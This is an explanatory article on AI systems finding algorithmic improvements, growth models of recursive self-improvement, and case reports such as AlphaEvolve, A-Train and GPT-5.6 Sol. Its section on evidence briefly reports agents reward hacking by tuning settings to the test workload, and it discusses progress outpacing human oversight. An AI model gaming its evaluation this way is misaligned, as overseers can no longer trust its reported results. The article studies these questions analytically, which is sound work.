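# AI systems that discover algorithmic improvements: what surveys and benchmarks show about self-sustaining acceleration

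## Algorithmic improvement and the feedback loop

An algorithmic improvement in AI is a change in method or code that reaches the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation. For most of the field's history people made these changes, but AI systems now make some of them. They write faster programs for AI chips, adjust how language models are trained and occasionally invent new algorithms. This raises the question of whether AI progress has begun to sustain itself, since a better algorithm could produce a better AI system, which could then find even better algorithms. A single improvement doesn't show that this is happening, because it may take more resources to find than it saves, or may not help find the next one.

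The idea of such a loop is much older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

### What counts as an improvement

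Suppose a team trains a model to a certain test score in 1,000 hours on a set of chips. An engineer then changes the training code, and the next run reaches the same score in 500 hours on the same chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts halving the compute (computing power) needed for a fixed score as a 2x efficiency gain. The team can save the 500 hours or run the new code for the full 1,000 and get a better model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both ways. One of its examples is OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

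*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines compute-equivalent gain more exactly. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new method needs only C/f(C), the gain is f(C). In the example above, f is 2 when C is 1,000 hours. The gain is written as a function of C because the same change might be worth 2x in a small run and 20x, or nothing, in a large one.

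Savings can arise in training a model, in running it, or in the software around it. A training gain makes the next model cheaper to produce. A gain in inference, which means running a finished model, lets a company run more copies on the same chips, including copies that do research. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this software "scaffolding".

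Improvements to the harness come quickly because they require no retraining, but they may not last. In *A-Train*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance and four universities built a system in which an AI coding agent speeds up the training of other models. Earlier systems of this type assigned planning, implementation and diagnosis to separate roles. Chen and colleagues dropped these roles because they found that stronger coding agents coordinated all three tasks unaided.

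A model that reasons for longer before answering gives a better answer by using more computation, so longer reasoning isn't an algorithmic improvement on its own.

### Training a language model, and where changes enter

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, then pre-train the model on it through a long series of small updates. In each update, the model predicts how a batch of texts continues, a formula (the training objective, or loss) scores the errors, and an algorithm (the optimizer) adjusts the weights to reduce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of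 chips. Developers then post-train the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, they put the model inside a harness and release it or use it themselves.

Chen and colleagues write training time as T = N × t, where N is the number of updates and t the average time per update. An improvement has to lower one of the two without raising the other by as much.

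Architecture, the layout of the network, can affect both. The biggest architectural change was from the LSTM, an older design that reads text step by step, to the transformer, which relates the parts of a passage to one another directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy quality threshold and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

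Changes to the optimizer or the objective mainly affect how many updates training needs. In *OPTScientist* (2026), four AI agents search for new optimizers: one frames hypotheses, one turns them into short programs, one compiles the programs and trains with them, and one reviews the results. A shared memory carries the failures into the next round. In one of the A-Train searches, the agent instead changed the objective, adding a term that also scored the model's predictions of the prompt. Each update was slightly slower, but training reached the target in fewer updates.

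Data can matter more than architecture, at least in small runs. *AutoData* (2026) cites a result from NanoChat, a public leaderboard for small training runs, in which swapping one public dataset for another cut the time to train a GPT-2 model by 27%. The AutoData agent writes its own rules for selecting documents, trains a small model on each selection, and revises the rules based on the model's score.

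Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out the arithmetic on the chip. A faster kernel shortens each training update without changing the learning method, for instance by fusing several operations into one so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back.

Such changes add up, but the total speedup depends on the baseline. In one A-Train test, which fine-tuned a small open model on programming data absent from the search, the agent's training program reached the quality target in 229 seconds. A tuned reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, took 3,224 seconds, or 14.1 times as long. Torchtitan, a faster training framework, took 803 seconds, or 3.5 times as long. During the search, the speedup over the PyTorch reference had been only about 7x. It was larger in the test partly because the agent's method of packing examples together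 removed more padding from the new dataset.

### From a find to a loop

A research agent is a language model with tools that proposes changes, runs experiments and keeps what works. In a typical round of A-Train, the agent looks for a bottleneck in the current training program, writes an edit, tries it on development data and submits it if it looks promising. A separate evaluator runs the edited program on data hidden from the agent and returns a rough verdict on speed and quality. An edit that passes becomes the starting point for the next round. *Athanor* (2026) gives its agents a broader task. Four agents, each using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and eight GPUs, diagnose the weaknesses of a small base model, run post-training experiments and revise the recipe without research advice from people.

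In both projects, one model does the research and a different model improves. A-Train's searches use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to speed up the training of small models from other companies, which leaves Claude's own weights unchanged.

Closing the loop takes a longer chain of events. An AI system proposes a change to the way its own developer trains or runs models. The developer tests the idea using experiment compute, which is computing power set aside for testing research ideas rather than running the AI that proposes them. The change still works at the scale of a leading model, and the developer adopts it. The next model is cheaper or more capable. When used for AI research, it finds further improvements with less effort than its predecessor would have needed. The loop stops if any of these steps fails. For example, the gain may disappear at large scale, or the new model may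 be better at conversation but not at research. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes the last step, specifically whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about.

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which an AI system's improvements make it, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the emphasis on the capacity to improve, rather than on task performance, to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s. Some organisations use the term more narrowly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 uses it to mean full automation, with no human intervention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet." *Recursive Criticality of AI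 Self-Improvement* (2026) instead treats it as a property of a whole research operation, including people and computers. The broad sense is more useful for questions about speed, because progress can accelerate with people involved and can stall even under full automation.

### Three claims that people run together

One well-checked case is enough to prove that AI found an improvement. The claim that AI speeds up research is about a rate, so it needs a comparison between research with and without AI. A list of discoveries, however long, is not such a comparison. The claim that the speed-up sustains itself is about how the rate changes over time.

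A hypothetical example shows the difference between the last two. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to double its training efficiency, and research agents cut that to six. If the next doubling also takes six months, or seven because the easy ideas have been used up, the laboratory has had a large speed-up but no runaway process. If the following doublings instead take five months, then four, then three, while staff and chips grow no faster than before, the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps getting faster because of its own results.

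Progress could follow the steeper path because AI could greatly expand the research workforce. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research, as GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out, and AI systems that can be copied and run in parallel might add the equivalent of millions. But each further gain is harder to achieve, and chips for experiments are in limited supply. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes this balance with a reproduction number, as in an epidemic model. The number marks the point where each gain in research ability raises productivity enough to outweigh the rising difficulty. Growth models express much the same balance as feedback strength, with 1 as the threshold.

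Faster progress over calendar time is weak evidence that acceleration in AI research has become self-sustaining. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, describes how progress can accelerate even as comparable improvements take more and more total work. More contributors join, people and machines share results more readily, and the added effort more than offsets the added difficulty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a growing share of AI labour does not demonstrate a sustained process, and that a better component may not make the whole system better at research.

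Governments have begun to follow the question because faster AI progress could affect oversight. In its primer, the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that faster progress would bring forward capabilities for cyberattacks and biological misuse, and could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. It adds that each generation of AI shapes the next more strongly as AI systems take over more of the work, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. On the day the primer came out, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI could improve faster than people can control it. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can control it* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says Burnham cited a finding by the institute that recursive self-improvement had sped up sharply in recent months. The finding only makes sense if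 the term is used broadly, because the primer's own definition would require the process to be fully automatic already.

Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reported that researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had warned that policymakers lack a reliable view of how far AI research is automated and depend too heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

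### Four tests for the evidence

Any reported discovery, benchmark score or productivity figure can bear on the feedback loop only as far as it helps to answer these questions:

- Is the improvement new and real?
- Does it matter for leading models?
- Did AI find it more cheaply than people would have?
- Does it make the next improvement easier?

Even checking whether a gain is real takes some care. Agents are good at reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. Chen and colleagues saw a mild form of this when their agents spent much of the search tuning settings such as the learning rate to suit the test workload, which raised the score without producing a reusable program. The evaluator therefore prevented agents from changing those settings. It also used held-out tests, whose tasks or data played no part in choosing the solution. Novelty is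 harder to establish, because a language model has been trained on much of the published literature and may be recalling a technique that looks inventive.

The history of algorithmic progress gives the most reason for caution about whether AI-discovered improvements will matter for leading models. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms had made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known changes one at a time on small models, most improved efficiency by less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7x improvement, but the changes together gave 7.9x. They estimate that, at 2023 levels of compute, the move to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and amount of data account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes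 improve efficiency far more in large training runs than in small ones. The largest model in these scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the figures for large runs are extrapolations. Still, if they are roughly right, research agents that work on small experiments will have trouble detecting the most valuable changes, and the many small improvements they find may produce a smaller combined gain than their separate results suggest.

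A-Train proposes measuring an improvement by the time it saves over all future uses, minus the time spent finding and checking it. Each search had a budget of 20 agent hours. If a search occupied the chip for all of that time, the training program described earlier, which saves about 50 minutes a run against the PyTorch reference, would make up for the search time after about 24 runs. Against torchtitan, it would take about 125. This measure leaves out the price of running the agent. It also compares programs only with other programs, so it doesn't show whether engineers with the same budget would have done as well. Chan and colleagues propose to test this with trials that set people, AI systems and mixed teams to the same research tasks.

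Very little evidence addresses the last question. Sunehag defines it in terms of recursive gain, in which an AI system helps build the next one, and the next one then needs less work for an improvement of similar size or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. A faster kernel meets this definition only partly, because it speeds up every later experiment of the same type, but only once and by a fixed factor. A-Train's library of verified edits comes somewhat closer, since it gives later searches a head start. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* observes that the agent with the highest score today will not necessarily produce the strongest descendants, so selecting the best system at each step can mislead.

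## Growth models: how strong the feedback must be

The balance between better research tools and rising difficulty has a standard form, an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Most models of self-improving AI build on it. Applied to AI, it reads:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a fixed score halves. R is research input, the effort put into finding improvements. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, they don't get harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a given amount of research produces, so a laboratory has to double R every time A doubles to keep the same yearly percentage gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others that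 found a similar pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, which needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

As long as people do the research, R rises only when laboratories hire more of them or give them more to work with. If AI does the research, a gain in efficiency also enlarges or improves the workforce. Suppose that R grows as A^λ. The exponent λ (lambda) combines how much AI labour an efficiency gain adds with how much of that labour turns into progress. Putting A^λ in place of R gives:

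growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and A's percentage growth rate increases as A rises. If the two are equal, the rate is constant. If λ is smaller, A keeps growing but the rate falls. The ratio r = λ/β is the feedback strength, and acceleration requires r above 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β = 1 and the first doubling lasts 12 months, then at λ = 1.2 each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, so the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. At λ = 0.8, each takes about 15% more, so the next three take 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months. The eleventh doubling takes 3 months at λ = 1.2 and 48 months at λ = 0.8. But the second doubling differs by only about three months, and a single delayed training run could hide that difference.

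### Estimates of r

The equation also applies to research by people, so r can be estimated before AI takes over. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, define r as the number of times software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. They collected estimates from several fields, most of them made by the research group Epoch AI:

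| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the closest match to modern AI, with estimates from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for algorithms in general is much rougher. Eth and Davidson divided the median efficiency gain, 28% a year, by the growth rate of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year.

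They then adjusted their estimate of r by judgement. Post-training methods might double r, and so might new capabilities that efficiency figures miss, so their best guess was 1 to 4. But the supply of chips multiplied during the years behind these estimates, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra experiments this allowed. They therefore lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the supply of chips stops growing. They put the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration in that world at 30% to 60%, once AI can do all AI research and if society doesn't intervene.

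Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. At r = 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software improves about 30-fold in the first year. At r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### When the supply of chips is fixed

Research also needs compute for experiments, and better algorithms don't add chips. How much this limits research depends on how well thinking can substitute for compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, a laboratory short of chips can compensate with more thinking, for instance by choosing its experiments better. When σ is below 1, more thinking soon adds little unless compute also grows.

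If σ = 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight, the standard formula for the research effort of L researchers with E units of experiment compute is 2EL/(E + L). One unit of each gives an effort of 1. If E stays at 1, effort rises to 1.8 with ten times as many AI researchers and to 1.98 with a hundred times as many, and it stays below 2 however many are added.

In the earlier case with β = 1 and λ = 1.2, r from labour alone is 1.2. Suppose efficiency and the AI workforce both quadruple. If research depended only on labour, the growth rate would then be 32% higher than at the start. With chips fixed and σ at 0.5, it falls to 44% of its starting value, despite the larger workforce.

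Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the general conditions for an explosion in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, λ only has to exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's weight in research, so with a weight of one half it would have to exceed twice β. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips stops the loop unless β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

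Whitfill and Wu also estimated σ, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so companies that could substitute compute for staff should have shifted heavily towards compute. When they counted raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, high enough that limited compute would not stop the feedback loop. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more research effort achieves nothing without more experiments.

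There is too little data to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but it distorts both if the true ratio changed over time.

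Eth and Davidson's main reply to the compute objection is that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments. If doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, both inputs double, and acceleration again requires only that λ exceed β, whatever the value of σ. The reply fails if useful experiments must grow with the largest models, because a company that uses its efficiency gains to build more capable models also needs more capable models to experiment on.

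Much therefore depends on whether small experiments predict large ones. OpenAI forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which supports Eth and Davidson's view. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the most valuable changes help mainly in large runs counts against it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this pattern might not persist, because researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs only because growing compute made those the most rewarding to look for. Human or AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for other kinds of algorithm.

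### Partial automation and training time

In the models so far, AI does all of the research. If it does only part, human work limits the pace. Suppose AI takes over 95% of the work in a research project and does it almost instantly. Human researchers can then spend all their time on the other 5%, giving it 20 times as much attention as before, so the project can go up to 20 times as fast. The limit is 10 times if AI does 90% of the work and 100 times if it does 99%. Each of these is a one-time gain, so the acceleration lasts only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining work.

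The parts of a training system have similar limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if kernels already use a chip at half its theoretical speed, AI can at most double that speed by writing better ones. They expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts it is good at until the other parts limit overall progress.

Outside money and other technologies could keep the process going. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the rest of the economy to the model, so that better AI raises output and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere leads to a singularity, or unbounded growth, within six years. Bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as automation spreads to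 new tasks fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, which a simulation cannot test.

Training runs add a delay, because a new idea can't improve the AI workforce until the next model is ready. Eth and Davidson show that this need not stop the loop if runs keep getting shorter. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, the limit is eight months. But a company must then use some of its efficiency gains to shorten runs, which leaves less for better models. Davidson estimates that getting from full automation to strongly superhuman AI would take between one and three times as long with retraining as without it.

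*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, sets a firmer limit on speed. In its model, a small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the gain doubles no more than twice a year, even if research between training runs takes no time.

### Where AI stands now

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to determine whether today's AI is above or below the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Across past models, doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much. They also assume that efficiency and research input have each roughly tripled every year, so doubling research input has approximately doubled efficiency. The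 loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain in capability at least doubles research input, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI multiplies their output by about four, an uplift of 4x. If there was no uplift when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, uplift has grown by about 9% per point. Growth of 15% per point would have produced an uplift of about 11x.

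Two of the inputs bias the 9% upward. Cunningham and colleagues consider the 4x very likely an overestimate, and an engineer's uplift exceeds the gain to research as a whole because research also depends on compute. But the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points have probably added more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

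The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests, because it depends on estimates of past progress that experts still dispute. The assumed tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who puts the gain across the whole development process at 10x a year. With everything else unchanged, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% and so reverses the answer. The 2.5x a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for pre-training at frontier scale raises the threshold to about 18%.

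Company budgets offer a cross-check. An Epoch AI study from 2023 implies that one index point has the same effect as running about 15% to 35% more copies of an AI researcher. Even at the top of that range, a company would have to spend about half of its R&D budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. At the bottom, even the entire budget would not quite be enough. No company publishes the share of its R&D budget that it spends this way. OpenAI has said that the part of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but the share could still be small because the starting level is unknown.

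In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note with the same title as the paper, written for the AI risk evaluation organisation METR, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) stress that the calibration is loose. They consider the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They list bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

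The results of Burtsev's scenarios depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. All the scenarios start from the same capability. Without feedback, AI reaches human level in 24 years, an interval Burtsev chose to match expert surveys. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that stays at or below 1, shortens this to about 21 years, and the strongest feedback he tries shortens it to four and a half. He also shows that laboratories that are each below the threshold can cross it together if they learn enough from one another's results, so estimates for a single company may miss part of the feedback.

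These models are only partly independent of one another. Whitfill, Davidson, Halperin and Trammell each worked on more than one of the studies discussed here. Nearly all the studies also adapt Jones's equation, which is the main reason they agree on where the threshold lies.

### The objection that improvement is lossy

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to the development of their successors but predicts that friction will keep progress "more linear than exponential". He argues that agents are good at improving one metric at a time, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. Adding agents also has diminishing returns, because a researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people can find useful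 work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone can for 300. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. Finally, Lambert expects people to keep deciding who gets the chips, and he doubts that any company would hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI models working alone.

For Lambert to be right, the share of research effort lost has to grow as the AI workforce grows, so that λ falls. If the share stayed constant at half, the growth rate would be half as high at every level of A, but it would still rise whenever λ exceeds β. Lambert claims that losses do grow when he writes that more compute and more agents bring more loss and repetition. His forecast of a linear trend is harder to interpret, because whether a trend looks linear depends on the scale. The Epoch index gains a fixed number of points per doubling of compute, so exponential growth in efficiency looks like a straight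 line on it.

The best reply is that the ability to use many researchers at once is itself a technology, and AI can improve it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds this ability to the growth model. A field can use only so much research effort at once, because some steps must wait for others and duplicated work adds little. If better tools raise this limit as fast as the workforce grows, the usual threshold for r still holds. If the limit rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole advances, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly than technology as a whole, automation makes growth faster but does not make it accelerate indefinitely.

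Trammell agrees with Lambert that copies of one model share the same blind spots, and that more chips can't speed up a training run whose steps must happen in order. But automated researchers can start with a colleague's full knowledge of a project and share every log and line of code, so switching from people to AI might bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Training could also make them more varied. One human manager can't direct Lambert's 300 agents. That limit would matter less if AI systems directed them, although he expects those systems to run into the same problem.

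His point about narrow research is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think a near-term acceleration is more likely in easily checked work, such as coding and mathematics, than in all kinds of work at once. An AI that improves only at easily checked work could raise efficiency quickly for a while and then stall on work it can't easily check.

### What would settle the question

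Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the existing debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. The models show which data would help most:

- **Efficiency growth.** Researchers need the compute that recent models took to train, along with tests of new methods at several sizes. One of METR's *Notes*, from April 2026, looks for evidence on AI research progress in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.
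- **Research input.** Companies would have to publish how much they spend on researchers, on experiment compute and on running AI for research, and how fast each is growing.
- **The research value of a better model.** A trial could give comparable teams successive models and the same chips, then compare how much verified progress they make. A survey that asks about uplift only once gives a level, when the model needs the change from one generation to the next.
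- **Substitution.** Ideally, a laboratory would assign labour and compute to its teams at random. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, which is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice of both.
- **Parallel work.** Trammell proposes setting larger and larger groups of agents to work on the NanoGPT problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other.
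- **Transmission.** Burtsev's model also needs the share of AI-made improvements that reach the next model, and the time they take to get there.

A measured speed-up, such as the one Anthropic reports in its own development work, can't replace these measurements. Burtsev shows that even a loop just above the threshold may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

We can learn even less from a single discovery, because every quantity on the list is a rate or a comparison. Suppose an agent finds a change that raises training efficiency by 1%. In the example with β = 1, the growth rate then rises by 0.2% if λ is 1.2 and falls by 0.2% if λ is 0.8. The same discovery fits both cases, and no laboratory could detect the difference in growth rate.

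## Case reports: algorithms found by AI

Individual discoveries show what AI systems can find, how much of the work people still do, and how valuable the results are. Most of the discoveries that companies have used come from the same procedure, in which a language model proposes a change to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

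### How the search works

The procedure became well known through FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2024) reports FunSearch's results on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension such that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that builds a set of 512. The language model wrote only one short function in that program, and people wrote the rest.

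Google DeepMind (2025) extended the idea to whole programs with AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on the company's Gemini models. A search goes like this:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs from its store and puts them into a prompt.
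3. The language models rewrite parts of the code to make new candidates.
4. The evaluator runs each candidate, rejects those that give wrong answers and scores the rest.
5. The best candidates go into the store, and the cycle returns to step 2.

A search that kept only the best program could spend all its time refining a poor approach. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to maintain variety. One evolves several populations of programs, called islands, side by side. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps good programs of different types, such as short and long ones.

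The search can only be as good as its evaluator, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides it. An evaluator for a kernel is fairly easy to provide, because a program can time the new kernel and compare its output with the old one's. Other problems take far more preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which looks at how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months refining what they asked for, as the results kept revealing constraints they had not thought to write down.

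### From a faster part to a faster whole

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster version of a kernel for training Gemini, which Google now uses. Google DeepMind reported that the new version runs 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google's engineers chose which kernel to improve and how to measure success.

The two percentages differ so much because the kernel is a small part of training. Suppose that a part takes up a share p of the total time, and that it becomes s times as fast. Then:

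share of total time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

A kernel that is 23% faster has s = 1.23, so it finishes the same work in about 19% less time. If this saves 1% of the total, p is 0.01/0.187, or roughly 5%. As s grows, the saving approaches p (Amdahl's law), so even an infinitely fast kernel could have cut training time by no more than about 5%. The 5% is rough because 1% is a round number. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share was between about 3% and 8%.

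Speeding up the same kernel again would save less training time. After the first improvement, the kernel takes up about 4.4% of the shortened training time, so another 23% speed-up would save 0.8%, and a third would save 0.7%. To keep saving 1% at a time, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up other parts of the training program, and people would have to write an evaluator for each.

A 1% gain in training efficiency saves a lot of money for a company that trains models as large as Gemini, but it does little to speed up AI research. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the field gains 1% about every three days.

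AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign tasks to machines in Google's data centers. According to Google Cloud, this recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The percentage is smaller than the kernel's, but it applies to all of Google's computing, including AI research.

In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the system's launch, Google DeepMind says it has deployed AlphaEvolve's algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure. Digital Today lists several examples. AlphaEvolve helped optimize the design of Google's next AI chips. In two days, it improved the rules for what a cache (a small, fast memory) should keep and discard, which can take people months. It reduced write amplification in Google's Spanner database by 20%, so the database does less extra writing for each piece of data it stores. Other changes cut the storage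 that software takes up by about 9%. To convert these percentages into a gain for AI research, we would need to know what share of the research each part accounts for.

The update reports that one customer, the payments company Klarna, doubled the speed at which it trains large transformer models. That is a far larger gain in overall training speed than Google got from its kernel, but Klarna's code probably left more room for improvement. As in A-Train, the size of a speed-up depends heavily on the baseline.

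### Three searches from 2026

AlphaEvolve's language models stay the same throughout a search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a method that uses reinforcement learning to update an open model's weights while it searches for a solution to a single problem. In a public contest for writing GPU kernels, where the organisers had set both the task and the tests, TTT-Discover's kernels were up to twice as fast as the previous best. The method also improved on the best known bound for a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős. Each search cost a few hundred dollars.

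TTT-Discover resembles self-improvement in that the model gets better at a search as it goes along. Each new search starts from the original model, though, because the training is meant to produce one excellent answer to one problem, not general skill. The method produced contest entries and mathematical records, none of which was part of a leading company's training system.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried a much simpler search, which he called autoresearch. He gave a coding agent the training script for a small language model and one score to improve, which measures how well the trained model predicts unseen text. The agent edits the script and trains a model for up to five minutes. It keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise reverts it.

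Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and each success increased training speed by about 0.6% on average. An agent that tries 700 edits and keeps whatever raises the score will also keep a few that did well by luck. The test on the larger model is good evidence that the 20 edits work as a group, but it doesn't show which ones mattered. Karpathy chose the problem and the metric, and used the result in his own public project. He had thought the project was already well tuned, so the agent found real gains that an expert had missed. However, both models were tiny by current standards, and Gundlach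 and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that gains in models this small predict gains in frontier models.

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, helped reduce its own running costs in production. Part of the work concerned speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens (words or pieces of words) and the large model checks all the predictions at once. If the draft model gets three tokens right, the large model produces at least three tokens in a single pass instead of one. The large model rejects wrong predictions, so a better draft model speeds up generation without making the answers worse.

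Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the size, structure and features of its draft model. It also launched and monitored the draft model's training, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. The improvements raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. Sol rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its models, which, together with related kernel work, cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI's engineers built tools to check that the new kernels compute the right answers.

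In another account of the same work, OpenAI says it took place "within a human-led process". People evidently set the direction, but Sol made more of the choices than AI did in the other cases. For example, it analysed how requests were spread over OpenAI's chips and found imbalances that the engineers had overlooked.

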